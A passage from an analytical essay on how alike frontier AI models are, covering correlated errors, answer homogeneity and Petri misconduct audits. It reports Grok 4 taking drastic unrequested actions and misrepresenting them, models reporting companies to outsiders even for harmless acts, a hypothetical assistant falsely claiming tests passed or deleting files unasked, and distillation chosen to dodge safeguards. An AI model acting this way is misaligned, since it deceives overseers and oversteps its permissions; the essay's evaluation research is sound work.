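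With text, they adapted a language model called RoBERTa in three ways. Failures coincided most when they left RoBERTa unchanged and trained only a small classifier on top of it. Retraining all of RoBERTa's weights made failures coincide less, and changing only 0.08% of the weights had about the same effect.

These experiments support the hypothesis for data better than for models. They used small classifiers doing different jobs, not frontier assistants doing the same job. Kim, Garg and colleagues have since looked for the pattern in large language models. Researchers also disagree about how much harm shared systems do. *Picking on the Same Person* warns that some people could be shut out everywhere, while *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) questions whether even a single shared algorithm makes this more likely.

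### Same ingredients, different conduct

For RoBERTa, changing less than 0.1% of the weights had as much effect as changing all of them. This is a reason not to judge how similar two models are by counting what they share. Post-training a frontier model may likewise matter more than the amount of training suggests.

Two developers could start from the same base model and train it to do long coding jobs. The first might have a written rule that the model must ask before deleting anything, and its raters might mark down answers that break the rule. The second might tell its raters to prefer models that finish the job without bothering the user. The two models would share almost all of their training text and might score the same on every coding benchmark, but the second developer's model would probably delete many more files without permission.

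Some developers publish rules for how their models should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution. A developer can use such a document to write example answers and to decide which outputs to reward, so differences between the documents can lead to differences between the models. But a published rule only shows what the developer intends. Readers can't see how many training examples the developer made from each line, or whether the model learned to follow the rule or only to recite it.

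Other differences are on record, although some of them rest on one company's word:

- Developers have private data. Microsoft, for example, trained Phi on artificial exercises that it designed to fill gaps in the model's mathematics.
- Fine-tuning is typically proprietary. Vu and colleagues treat the overlap in web text as established, but they describe fine-tuning as the stage where each company applies its own data and methods.
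- A student can depart from its teacher on purpose. Anthropic alleges that DeepSeek had Claude write answers to politically sensitive questions that would get past Chinese censorship, probably so that DeepSeek's own models could learn to avoid those topics.
- Safeguards may not pass from teacher to student. Anthropic claims that a model distilled from Claude gains its reasoning ability without the protections against misuse.

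The claim about safeguards is plausible because some protections are separate filters that check requests before or after the model sees them, and a student model can't learn those from ordinary answers. If Anthropic is right, distillation would make models more alike in ability but leave them different in which requests they refuse. That would weaken the argument from low variation, in which general similarity is a reason to expect similar conduct.

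According to Anthropic, Zhipu's researchers first tried to distil hacking skills from Fable, but gave up when its safeguards spoiled the results. They then moved to Anthropic's older Opus 4.6 and another American company's best model, because they judged the safeguards on those to be weaker. Zhipu was not a typical customer, and resistance to misuse is only one part of how a model behaves, but the safeguards evidently differed enough for a determined customer to notice and switch models.

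## Do different models make the same errors?

Suppose models A and B each fail 10 of 100 tasks. If they have 8 failures in common, a user who tries B whenever A fails will still be stuck on 8 tasks. If they have only 1 in common, the user will be stuck on 1.

Now suppose that A and B have 8 failures in common and a new model, C, fails only 2 tasks, both among those 8. A and B are useless as backups for C, because they fail every task that C fails. But if all their customers move to C, the failure rate across the market falls from 10% to 2%.

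The market can select for reliability only if models fail at different rates, while a backup model is useful only if it fails on different tasks from the main one. Research on correlated errors mostly measures whether models fail on the same tasks. A high overlap suggests that models work alike, which gives some support to the argument that low variation limits market selection, but it doesn't show that the models fail equally often.

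In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) call it a "conjunctive error" when every model in a group fails on the same item. Shared data can make such errors much more likely. For example, if a rare group of qualified job applicants is missing from the data, every model may reject them. Fixing this requires more data. Retraining on the same data with a different random seed won't help, because nothing in the data distinguishes these applicants from unqualified ones. This is one way the component-sharing hypothesis could be true, but the paper is theoretical and doesn't measure how often real models fail together.

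### The same wrong answer

Kim and colleagues measured how much models' errors overlap in three sets of models. The largest set came from a leaderboard on Hugging Face, a site where developers share open models. Another came from HELM, a collection of tests run by Stanford that also covers closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In both sets, the models answered multiple-choice exam questions in subjects such as law, history and computer science. For these questions, overlap is how often two models pick the same wrong answer when both are wrong.

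For the third set, Kim and colleagues asked 20 models to rate how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions. They rated 450 of the pairs themselves and measured each model's error as the difference between its rating and theirs.

| | Hugging Face | HELM | Résumés |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 | 20 |
| Items per model | 12,032 | 14,042 | 1,800 |
| Measure | Same wrong answer when both err | Same wrong answer when both err | Correlation of rating errors |
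| Typical value | 0.42 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| Value if errors were random | 0.13 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Effect of same company | +0.066 | +0.022 | +0.021 |
| Effect of same architecture | +0.076 | not measured | not measured |
| Effect if both models are one standard deviation more accurate | +0.050 | +0.135 | +0.086 |

The chance value is lower on Hugging Face because most of its questions have ten options, while those on HELM have four. All the model pairs on Hugging Face and 97.5% of those on HELM agreed more often than chance. The strangest pair was Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3. Both were wrong on about 22% of all questions, and on those they gave the same wrong answer 99.87% of the time. Two copies of one model would produce similar results, but Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement linking text-unicorn and Palmyra X v3.

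The regressions behind the table estimate how much each characteristic adds to a pair's agreement when the others stay the same. Coming from the same company adds surprisingly little, and for résumés the effect could easily be due to chance. The architecture effect on Hugging Face is a bit larger, but it probably reflects more than network design, because many models with the same architecture label are versions of Alibaba's Qwen or Meta's Llama that other people have fine-tuned, so they also share most of their training.

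Accuracy has a larger effect on shared errors, at least on HELM. When two models of average accuracy from different companies were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. The regression predicts that this rate would be about 74% if both models were one standard deviation more accurate. Kim and colleagues conclude that the errors of models from different companies may be becoming more alike as the models improve.

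Part of this agreement may be due to the questions. The chance values are based on models picking at random among the wrong options, but exam writers often include a wrong option that looks right. Weak models may guess almost at random, while strong ones choose only the most plausible wrong options, so agreement would rise with accuracy even among models with nothing else in common. Kim and colleagues concede that better models may prefer wrong answers that are closer to the right one. The answer key may also contain mistakes, in which case models that answer those questions correctly will all give the same "wrong" answer.

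Although their errors overlapped, the HELM models differed a lot in how often they erred. The open model OLMo 7B answered 29% of the questions correctly, while GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 405B all scored in the 80s. Buyers could therefore select on large differences in accuracy across the whole list, but only on much smaller ones among the leading models.

### Overlap against accuracy

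Kim and colleagues also simulated how overlap between models would affect a job market. In one simulation, 20 firms each interviewed the quarter of applicants that its model ranked highest. If the firms had ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% of applicants would have got no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of those people may have been plainly unsuitable for the job, but applicants don't get 20 independent chances even when firms choose different models.

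In another simulation, each firm could hire only one person. Firms hired the best applicants when they used the latest models from five companies, even though those models were more correlated than models picked at random. Their greater accuracy more than made up for the lack of variety.

Models that grade other models tend to overrate weaker ones, as Kim and colleagues found, and they also favour models similar to themselves. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine models grade other models' written answers without an answer key. One judge, the largest of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, rated a small Qwen model 71% correct and a much larger Llama model 67% correct. On the multiple-choice version of the test, the Llama model scored 51% and the small Qwen model 41%. All nine judges gave higher scores to models whose errors resembled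 their own, even after the analysis controlled for accuracy. A company that uses its current model to test possible replacements may therefore choose one that makes similar errors.

### CAPA

Goel and colleagues measured the resemblance with a metric of their own, chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement, or CAPA. It corrects for the fact that good models agree a lot simply because they are both right. Two independent models that are each 90% accurate will both be right on 81% of questions. CAPA is the share of the possible agreement beyond chance that two models actually reach:

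**CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)**

The two terms work as follows:

- Observed agreement uses the probabilities that the models give to each option. For each question, the analyst multiplies the two models' probabilities for every option and adds up the products, then averages over all questions. If both models always put 100% on one option, this is just the share of questions on which they give the same answer.
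- Expected agreement is P₁ × P₂ + (1 − P₁) × (1 − P₂) × the average of 1/(number of options − 1). P₁ and P₂ are the average probabilities that the two models give to the correct option. The first part covers agreement on right answers. The rest covers agreement on wrong ones, again on the assumption that independent models spread their errors evenly over the wrong options.

Suppose two models each get 80% of four-option questions right and are always fully confident. By chance, both would be right on 64% of questions and would give the same wrong answer on 1.3%, so expected agreement is 65.3%. If they actually give the same answer on 80%, CAPA is 14.7/34.7, or 0.42. A value of 0 means two models agree as often as independent models of the same accuracy, and a negative value means they agree less often.

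To see how similarity changes with capability, Goel and colleagues sorted 130 open models from the Hugging Face leaderboard into five groups by accuracy. They compared each model with the models from other developers in its group. Similarity, measured by CAPA, was higher in the more accurate groups in all 14 subjects of one benchmark and most tasks of another. The trend was steeper among models tuned to follow instructions than among base models.

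One comparison suggests that post-training is partly responsible for the similarity between models. The Falcon family includes a transformer version and a version built on a different design called Mamba. Among the base models, Falcon's transformer was more similar to Falcon's Mamba (a CAPA of 0.06) than to the transformers of Llama (0.04) or Mistral (0.02). After instruction tuning, it was more similar to the other companies' transformers (0.17 and 0.16) than to Falcon's Mamba (0.11). The comparison covers only a handful of small models, but it fits the idea that different developers' post-training makes their models more alike.

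Part of the trend could come from how CAPA handles confidence. CAPA counts agreement as if each model drew its answer at random from its probabilities, so two identical models that both give 60% to the right answer on every two-option question have a CAPA of 0. Models that become more confident can therefore seem to become more alike. However, Goel and colleagues found a similar rise with a version of CAPA that ignores probabilities, so confidence is probably not the whole explanation. A measure that compares the models' full probability distributions showed no clear trend.

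They also checked whether hard questions explained the rise in similarity with capability, by grouping questions according to how many models got them right. Average similarity was about the same at every level of difficulty, though slightly higher for the hardest questions. This is some evidence against difficulty as the explanation. But the check averaged strong and weak models together, so it doesn't show that the rise would remain if the similarity calculation accounted for each question's difficulty.

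### Errors that share an outcome

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026), a study of forecasting, reports some of the highest error correlations between models from different companies. Spiro asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of a "yes" on 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The answers were already known, and each model's error was its forecast minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). The correlation between the errors of GPT-4o and Claude was 0.82, and the correlations for the other two pairs were 0.75 and 0.74.

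Spiro compares these values with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters, taken from an earlier study, and concludes that the three models amount to a single oracle with noise. But the calculation doesn't correct for the fact that all the errors on a question are measured against the same outcome. If the answer is yes, every forecast below 100% is too low, and if it is no, every forecast above 0% is too high, so the errors of any two forecasters are correlated.

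The effect is large. Suppose half of the questions resolve yes, and for each question two people each toss their own coin to choose a forecast of 30% or 70%. Their forecasts are unrelated, yet their errors have a correlation of 0.86, higher than for any pair of models in the study.

Forecasters with some skill can also make correlated errors without any special similarity between them. Suppose two forecasters each have a hunch that is right three times out of four, say 75% or 25% accordingly, and are misled independently of each other. The correlation of their errors is 0.75. Their Brier score, which is the average squared error, is 0.19, close to the 0.18 that GPT-4o and Gemini achieved. In general, if equally skilled forecasters are well calibrated and their forecasts are related only through the outcome, the correlation equals their Brier score divided by the variance of the outcomes.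 That variance can't exceed 0.25, so forecasters as accurate as the three models would have a correlation of about 0.7 or more without any special similarity. This is a rough benchmark because the models were not perfectly calibrated, but by this measure similarity accounts for only a small part of their correlations of 0.74 to 0.82.

Spiro's test would have been fairer if it had correlated the forecasts separately for questions that resolved yes and questions that resolved no, or had calculated the errors of individual people on the same 568 questions. Spiro did address the possibility that the models had seen the answers in training. All three models were right and extremely confident on 27% of the questions, and excluding those questions hardly changed the average correlation, from 0.77 to 0.78.

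The uncorrected number is still useful for averaging the models' forecasts. At a correlation of 0.77, averaging three models reduces the error variance by only about 15% compared with using one. All three models also overestimated the chance of a yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, and averaging can't remove a bias they share. But neither fact shows that the models are more alike than three separate human experts would be.

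The same problem affects the 0.65 for résumés. Each model's error is its rating minus the same human rating, so if the human was too harsh on an applicant, all 20 models will appear too generous. The multiple-choice results don't have this problem because they count identical wrong answers.

### Hard questions or shared blind spots?

Models that fail independently can also look alike because some tasks are harder than others for every model. Suppose no model fails any of 80 easy tasks, and each model fails a random half of 20 hard ones. Two models will each fail about 10 of the 100 tasks, and about 5 of those failures will be on the same tasks. An analyst who knows only that each model fails 10% of tasks would expect 1 shared failure, and could mistake the extra overlap for evidence of shared blind spots when it comes only from the difference in difficulty.

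Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) argue in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that a study's findings depend largely on its null model, which is the analyst's assumption about how often independent models would agree. Garg also co-wrote the study that found correlated errors on Hugging Face and HELM, so he is partly re-examining his own results.

To allow for difficulty, Jo and colleagues used item response theory, a method for analysing exams. It estimates the ability of each student and the difficulty of each question from the pattern of right and wrong answers. For models, the formula is:

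**chance that a model gets an item right = Φ(a × θ + d)**

Here θ is the model's ability, d is how easy the item is, and a is how strongly success on the item depends on ability. The function Φ turns any number into a probability. If a is 1 and d is 0, a model with an ability of 1 succeeds 84% of the time. On a harder item with d at −2, the same model succeeds 16% of the time.

Jo and colleagues then proceeded in three steps:

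1. They fitted the formula to all the answers, which gave a predicted chance of success for each model on each item.
2. They subtracted this prediction from the actual result, which was 1 for right and 0 for wrong.
3. They calculated how far these leftovers rose and fell together between models. Any correlation that remained was agreement that ability and difficulty couldn't explain.

They counted each answer option as a separate item, so each could have its own difficulty. This adjusts for wrong options written to tempt test takers, which the earlier chance values did not account for.

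Their first experiment used 72 models from HELM and 451 from Hugging Face. When they gave every question the same difficulty, the models' residuals were strongly correlated, much as in the earlier studies. When they let difficulty vary by question, most of the correlation disappeared, and for some pairs of models it went from strongly positive to slightly negative. This suggests that many models make the same errors mainly because the same questions are hard for all of them.

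The second experiment shows why that conclusion may be premature. Jo and colleagues still adjusted for difficulty but changed which models they included. With only OpenAI's models, they found almost no remaining correlation, though these models presumably have a lot in common. As they added models from other companies, the OpenAI models began to look correlated. They also trained 40 random forests, a simple kind of prediction program, to guess people's incomes from census data. The forests likewise looked independent until they added other kinds of programs to the analysis.

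The method estimates difficulty from the models' own answers. If all the models in a study have the same blind spot in chemistry, they will all fail the chemistry questions, and the fitted formula will rate chemistry as hard. Uniformity is therefore hardest to measure when the models are uniform, because someone would have to add a model that is good at chemistry to reveal the blind spot.

A more flexible formula can't settle the matter either. Jo and colleagues prove that, with enough hidden factors, a null model that treats the AI models as independent can reproduce any pattern of answers. As they added dimensions of ability to the null model, the leftover correlation between AI models shrank towards zero in both datasets. Analysts therefore have to decide beforehand which sources of agreement count as innocent, because they can't determine this from the data.

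Jo and colleagues give two possible explanations for the HELM results. The models may be independent once difficulty is taken into account, or they may be so alike that a shared weakness looks like difficulty. When Jo and colleagues allowed for two kinds of ability instead of one, the HELM models still lined up along a single scale that closely followed overall accuracy, which is compatible with both explanations. The Hugging Face models split into two clusters that neither accuracy nor subject could explain, but that largely matched developer and model family. Jo and colleagues conclude that there is some real uniformity among the Hugging Face models. But that dataset contains many versions of the same few base models, so the finding is weaker evidence of uniformity among models from rival frontier developers.

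Why models fail on the same tasks makes no difference to a user whose model has just failed, because a second model that also fails is no help, but it matters a great deal for what a new developer could achieve. If the overlap comes from a gap in the training data that everyone uses, a developer with different data could sell a model that succeeds where the others fail. If the tasks are hard, different data may not help, and the developer will need a more capable model. For the argument from low variation, overlap due to difficulty is poor evidence that shared ingredients have made models behave alike.

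### Newer models

In *FailureScope*, Saban (2026) tested more recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Saban works at Patronus AI, a company that sells tools for evaluating AI. At least one of four frontier models failed 1,253 of 2,664 short tasks from six benchmarks. Saban classes 836 of those 1,253 tasks, or two thirds, as "universal failure", which seems to mean that all four models failed. This is a very large overlap, but faulty scoring may explain part of it, because a scoring program that rejects correct answers will fail every model on the same task. The benchmarks include elementary mathematics and other old tests on which such models usually do well, so universal failure on almost a third of all the tasks suggests that some of the scoring was faulty.

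The results for longer conversations are more detailed. Saban gave five models 363 tasks and grouped the tasks by which models failed them. Some of the groups were:

- 162 tasks, mostly from late in a conversation, that all five models failed.
- 42 tasks that none of them failed.
- 21 tasks that GPT-5.4 nearly always failed and the other four never did.
- 10 tasks that the GPT and Claude models mostly failed and DeepSeek never did. Saban treats this group as a hypothesis because it is so small.

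Switching models would not have helped on the 162 tasks, unless some of those failures were also due to faulty scoring. On the 21 tasks, switching from GPT-5.4 to any of the other four models would have helped. So even recent models can share many failures while one of them also fails where the others succeed.

The other studies tested much older models. The newest models in Kim and colleagues' HELM data date from October 2024, judging by the version names. Goel and colleagues studied open models from about the same time, and Spiro used GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Leading models are replaced in less than a year, so buyers have already switched from nearly all of these to newer ones.

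In 2024, leading models from different companies very probably gave the same wrong answers much more often than random guessing would produce. They probably still do, though this is less certain. If agreement keeps rising with accuracy, today's models should agree more than those of 2024 did. However, as models approach a perfect score on a test, faulty questions make up a growing share of their remaining errors, so high agreement on an old benchmark becomes less informative. It is still unknown whether current frontier models share errors more often than the difficulty of their tasks can explain. Finding out would require question-by-question results for current models, along with results from people or deliberately unusual models, so that a weakness common to the frontier models isn't mistaken for difficulty.

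## Do different models give the same answers to open questions?

Open questions have no wrong answers, so researchers have to compare the text of models' answers rather than count shared mistakes. Their conclusions depend a great deal on how they compare the texts.

### Embedding similarity

The usual tool is an embedding model, a neural network that turns a text into a vector, which is a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Its training gives texts with related meanings vectors that point in similar directions. Researchers then measure the angle between two vectors by its cosine:

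**cosine similarity = (a · b) / (length of a × length of b)**

The product a · b multiplies the numbers in matching positions and adds the results. For the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3), a · b is 24 and both lengths are 5, so the similarity is 24/(5 × 5), or 0.96. Vectors that point the same way score 1, and vectors at right angles score 0. When a paper reports that two models are "80% similar", it usually means an average cosine of 0.8. It doesn't mean the models share 80% of their words or ideas.

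Developers build embedding models mainly for search, to find texts on the same subject. These models are less good at telling whether two texts agree. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two language models described a linear graph, a chain of points joined by lines. One answer correctly gave the end points one connection each. The other gave every point two, which would make a closed loop. The answers had an embedding similarity of 0.852, but human raters gave the pair 3 out of 5 for similarity of meaning and 1 out of 5 for form.

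Eight people rated 90 such pairs. Embedding similarity had a correlation of 0.42 with their ratings of meaning and 0.14 with their ratings of form. A method that matched the two answers sentence by sentence had a higher correlation with the meaning ratings, 0.61. The raters often disagreed about meaning, which limits how closely any measure could match their ratings.

### The Artificial Hivemind

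*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known evidence that different models give similar answers. It tested more than 70 models on 100 open-ended questions from real chatbot conversations, with 50 answers per question from each model. Among the 25 models in the main results, the average similarity between two models' answers ranged from 71% to 82%, depending on the pair. DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o, made by rival companies, scored 81%. When asked to describe a range of iPhone cases, both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our". Individual models also repeated themselves. In 79% of cases, a model's 50 answers to a question had an average similarity above 80%.

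In the study's most famous example, the 25 models wrote metaphors about time. Jiang and colleagues reported that the 1,250 answers formed two main clusters, around "time is a river" and "time is a weaver".

In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) repeated this test with 15 mostly newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. They also reanalysed answers from 43 of the original models. The two clusters had appeared in a two-dimensional plot of the embeddings. In the new data, such a plot captured only 25 to 41% of the variation, and every clustering method they applied to the full embeddings found more than two clusters.

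They also had a language model read each answer and record what it compared time to, a method that doesn't use embeddings. Of the new answers, 80.5% compared time to a river, 18.4% to a sculptor, 16.4% to a pickpocket and 13.6% to a weaver, with some answers offering several metaphors. Of the original models' answers, 90.2% used the river and only 3.3% the weaver.

The two-cluster description was wrong, but the models' answers were still similar. Among the new answers in which a model settled on a single metaphor, 85% used the river. But time is an unusually uniform topic. Across the 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tested, the most common idea accounted for an average of 48% of the answers that their labelling model could classify. People have also compared time to a river since antiquity, so the models may be reproducing a human habit.

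### How similar is similar?

A similarity of 0.8 is hard to interpret without a baseline. Jiang and colleagues used random pairs of answers, which scored between 0.1 and 0.2, but most of those pairs answered different questions. A blurb for an invented religion and an essay on oxygen would have little in common even if the same model wrote both. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge in the current version of the paper that random pairs are only a guide to the scale.

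Schaeffer and colleagues used a stricter null model, made of pairs of answers that respond to the same question with different ideas, such as a river metaphor and a thief metaphor. The median similarity of these pairs was 0.70 to 0.72. Between 20 and 32% of them scored above 0.8, depending on whether a language model or a clustering algorithm decided which ideas were different. Answers to the same question share a subject, much of their vocabulary and a chatty tone, so they score high even when their ideas differ.

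Some of the effect remains after this comparison. In one of the original tests, 61% of pairs scored above 0.8, two to three times the rate for pairs with different ideas. However, both answers in each pair came from the same model, so this is evidence that a model repeats itself, not that different models give similar answers. For pairs of different models, the original averages range from 0.71 to 0.82. The least similar models score about the same as two different ideas, and the most similar score well above that.

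Another of the original measurements was based on the 50 most similar of the 1,250 answers to each question. On average, these came from about eight models. They would all come from one model if every model's answers were distinct, and, according to Schaeffer and colleagues, from about 22 if the models were interchangeable. The actual figure suggests that models overlap a lot but still give some distinctive answers.

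The most useful comparison is with people. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online but suspected that AI had written most of them. Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026), in *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, instead used a collection of volunteers' answers to 390 prompts in 13 languages, with about three people answering each. They compared these with answers from 23 open-weight models:

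| Who wrote the two answers | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| Two different people | 0.657 |
| Two different models | 0.750 |
| The same model twice | 0.857 |

Answers from different models were more alike than answers from different people in 12 of the 13 languages. The exception was Basque, which the models handled badly. Some of the smallest models produced nonsense in languages other than English, and nonsense answers make models look diverse.

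This is the best evidence so far that models' answers are more alike than people's, but the gap of 0.093 is much smaller than the comparison with random pairs suggested. Part of the gap may also come from length, since the models' answers were about four times as long as the volunteers'. Davey and colleagues checked the effect of length by shortening the answers, but only when they compared answers from the same model. They tested no closed models, such as GPT, Claude or Gemini.

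Evidence that doesn't use text embeddings also suggests that different models give similar answers. *Expressing Social Emotions* (2026) compares how models and people rate emotions. Ratings from different models had an average correlation of 0.72, against 0.47 between models and people.

### Are models becoming more alike?

Two studies from 2026 seem to disagree about the trend. In *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026) tested 68 models from 12 providers, released between March 2023 and July 2026. They measured distance as 1 minus cosine similarity, and compared only models from different providers released at around the same time.

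One test was the Alternate Uses Task, in which the model lists unusual uses for objects such as a shoe or a hammer. The average distance fell from about 0.50 among the earliest models to below 0.40 among the latest. On the 100 questions from the Hivemind study, it fell only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32. The distance fell in all 1,000 repetitions of the analysis, each with a different random choice of models to represent the providers.

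The larger fall is hard to interpret because Patel and colleagues embedded each list of uses as a single text. If newer models write longer lists, two lists will probably share more of the obvious uses, even if each also contains original ones. The smaller fall comes from questions that people actually ask, and it is slight for a period of more than three years.

Qiu and colleagues compared answers on 25 measures, from their meaning to their punctuation. To track change over time, they used 15 models, one per year from each of five families from 2024 to 2026. Answers from the same model became more alike on 17 of the 22 measures that changed significantly. Differences between models changed significantly on 21 measures and grew on 14 of them.

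They also took a snapshot of 18 models, made up of these 15 and three others, and calculated how close different models are on each measure:

**closeness = (random distance − distance between models) / (random distance − distance within a model)**

Random distance is the average for answers picked from all questions and models. A closeness of 1 means that two models' answers differ no more than two answers from one model, and 0 means that they differ as much as random answers. Some of the results were:

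| Measure | Closeness in the snapshot | Change in distance between models, 2024 to 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding of the whole answer | 0.905 | −10.0% |
| Sentence-by-sentence matching | 0.805 | +9.6% |
| Use of lists | 0.700 | −39.8% |
| Longest shared sequence of words | 0.505 | +3.2% |
| Length | 0.433 | +31.5% |
| Variety of vocabulary | 0.332 | +78.0% |
| Stock opening phrases | 0.115 | +85.1% |
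| Stock closing phrases | 0.101 | +169.0% |

Both studies found that models from different developers have moved closer together on whole-answer embeddings, the only measure they share. They conflict on the other measures, and counting the measures on each side (14 against 7) doesn't settle it, because a measure of a habit like closing with "I hope this helps" counts as much as a measure of content. On content alone, the evidence is mixed. Models increasingly write about the same general topics, but their individual sentences match less well. The sentence measure deserves some extra weight because it was closer to human judgements of meaning. However, answers also came to differ more in length, and a long answer will contain sentences that have no match in a short one.

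The 0.905 for embeddings is less striking than it looks. Random answers mostly respond to different questions and are 0.895 apart on average, so almost any two answers to the same question look close by comparison. The distance is 0.101 between two answers from one model and 0.176 between answers from different models.

These distances also show a problem with using one answer per question, as Patel and colleagues did. Suppose that in 2023 two models each chose "river" half the time and "thief" the other half. An analyst who took one answer from each would find different metaphors in half of the comparisons. If both models always chose "river" by 2026, the analyst would find no differences and might conclude that the models had converged. But the models were interchangeable in both years, and each had only become more repetitive.

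With cosine distance, we can separate lasting differences between models from variation in each model's own answers by subtracting the average distance within a model from the average distance between models. In the snapshot, the average distance between models is 0.176, of which 0.075 is lasting difference and the rest is variation within each model. Only the lasting difference gives a buyer a reason to choose one model over another. Qiu and colleagues found that models had become more repetitive on most measures, so some of the convergence in the larger study may come from models repeating themselves more.

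The samples differ too. The 15 models behind the trend in Qiu and colleagues are all small, open-weight models, from families such as Google's Gemma and IBM's Granite. The three extra models in the snapshot (DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and GPT-5.4 Nano) were lightweight, so none of the 18 was a flagship when it came out. The trend also rests on only five models a year, which make ten pairs. The 68 models in Patel and colleagues include frontier models such as Claude Fable 5, but also small ones such as a version of Llama with 3 billion weights. Neither study shows the trend for frontier models alone. Most likely, leading models' answers are slowly becoming more alike in their general content, but it is unclear whether their more specific points are too.

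### Why answers might converge

Qiu and colleagues also followed two open models, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, through post-training. The embedding distance between their answers fell from 0.252 after supervised fine-tuning to 0.172 after training on preferences between pairs of answers, then to 0.164 after reinforcement learning with checkable answers. The two models' stock openings and closings, however, became more different. Two small models are not much evidence, but the result fits the earlier finding that instruction tuning made models from different developers more alike.

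The Hivemind study suggests a reason. Jiang and colleagues had 25 people rate each of 750 answers and compared their ratings with those of reward models, which developers use to score outputs during training. The scores followed the human ratings less closely when people thought the answers were about equally good. A reward model may therefore score one of several equally good answers above the rest, and training will push the language model towards it. This explains why one model repeats itself, but it explains similarity between different companies' models only if their reward models score the same answers highest, which the study didn't test.

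### Telling models apart

Although different models give similar answers, it is easy to tell which one wrote a text. In *Source Identification Is Not Fitness Testing* (2026), a program using only the words in a text identified which of seven models wrote it 98.7% of the time, compared with about 14% for guessing. After another program rewrote the texts in a different style, accuracy fell to 29.0%, so most of the clues were in the style.

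Paraphrasing alone reduced the accuracy to 53.1%, but in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025), classifiers did about as well on paraphrased or translated texts as on the originals. They did worse on summaries, which remove detail as well as style. Models may therefore also differ in which details they include and how they order them, so it is only roughly right to say that they give the same substance in different styles.

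Buyers can act on these differences. Someone who dislikes long answers and cheerful closing phrases can find a model without them, and if enough customers do the same, the market's average style will change. Buyers who want different ideas have less choice, though switching still helps. On the volunteers' prompts, answers from different models varied more than repeated answers from the same model. Customers can also get some variety without switching. When Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, the most common idea's share of classifiable answers fell from 48% to about 35%, though the number of different ideas didn't clearly rise.

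None of this research measures honesty or obedience. Suppose two coding assistants both report "All tests pass", but only one of them ran the tests. Their reports would have a cosine similarity of 1 and match on all 25 text measures, yet one is false. Two honest assistants could score much lower if one wrote a paragraph and the other a list. The prompts in these studies are also requests for things like jokes, gift ideas and opinions, which give a model little opportunity to hide a failure or delete a file without permission.

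## How much models differ in measured misconduct

The most direct test of premise 3 is to put several models in the same situation many times and count how often each one misbehaves. Researchers have done this for fraud, sabotage, leaks and lying, mostly in simulated companies. Their results contradict any general claim that frontier models differ little in alignment-relevant traits. In one test, a model misbehaved in all 20 runs while two others never did, though in another test the differences between models were no larger than chance would produce.

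### Automated audits with Petri

Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) introduced an open-source tool that runs such tests automatically. An audit has three steps:

1. A researcher writes a short scenario, called a seed instruction. In one of them, a hospital administrator asks an AI system to review a patient's case, and the files reveal that the hospital shuts down systems that favour expensive treatments.
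2. An auditor, which is itself a language model, plays the people in the scenario and simulates the software. It can rewind the conversation and try a different approach.
3. A judge, another language model, reads the transcript and scores it on 36 dimensions, such as deception of the user and self-preservation.

In October 2025 Anthropic ran 111 seed instructions on 14 models. Five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each served as both auditor and judge, which gave 555 transcripts and 2,775 scores for every model tested. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 roughly tied for the best results, and their scores for cooperating with misuse were half those of earlier Claude models. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored worst for deceiving users unprompted, closely followed by Grok 4 and Kimi K2.

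Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) repeated the exercise in January with newer models, using 181 seed instructions, two auditors and three judges, which gave 1,086 scores per model. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 performed best, at about the same level. OpenAI's models were the least likely to take drastic actions nobody had asked for. Grok 4 stood out for taking such actions and then misrepresenting them when questioned.

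These scores rank models but don't measure how often a model misbehaves. Each score is an average over all the seed instructions, many of which aren't designed to elicit the behaviour being scored, so a score of 0.1 for deception doesn't mean that a model lies in a tenth of its conversations. Anthropic says the scores are rarely useful in absolute terms. The scores suggest that the best models from two rival companies are close overall, while models from other companies do worse on deception. Models with similar overall scores can still differ on single traits, such as how readily they act without permission.

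Anthropic designed these tests and sells some of the models in them. When it announced the testing tool *Petri*, it ranked its own Sonnet 4.5 slightly ahead of GPT-5, though it called the evaluation "very provisional". Using judge models from rival companies is a partial safeguard, but GPT-5 showed a bias towards OpenAI's models, rating them as less misaligned than the other judges did. Changing the judge also cannot correct for Anthropic's choice of scenarios. Anthropic has since handed Petri to another organisation, Meridian Labs, which should reduce the conflict of interest in future versions.

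The wording of a scenario can matter as much as its subject. In one experiment, Anthropic gave models evidence of wrongdoing inside a fictional company and counted how often they reported it to outsiders. A suspicious remark such as "The FDA cannot find out about this" measurably affected two Claude models but not the others, so a small change to a scenario can change the gap between two models. Some models also reported companies for harmless acts, such as putting sugar in candy.

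### Sabotage, fraud and leaks

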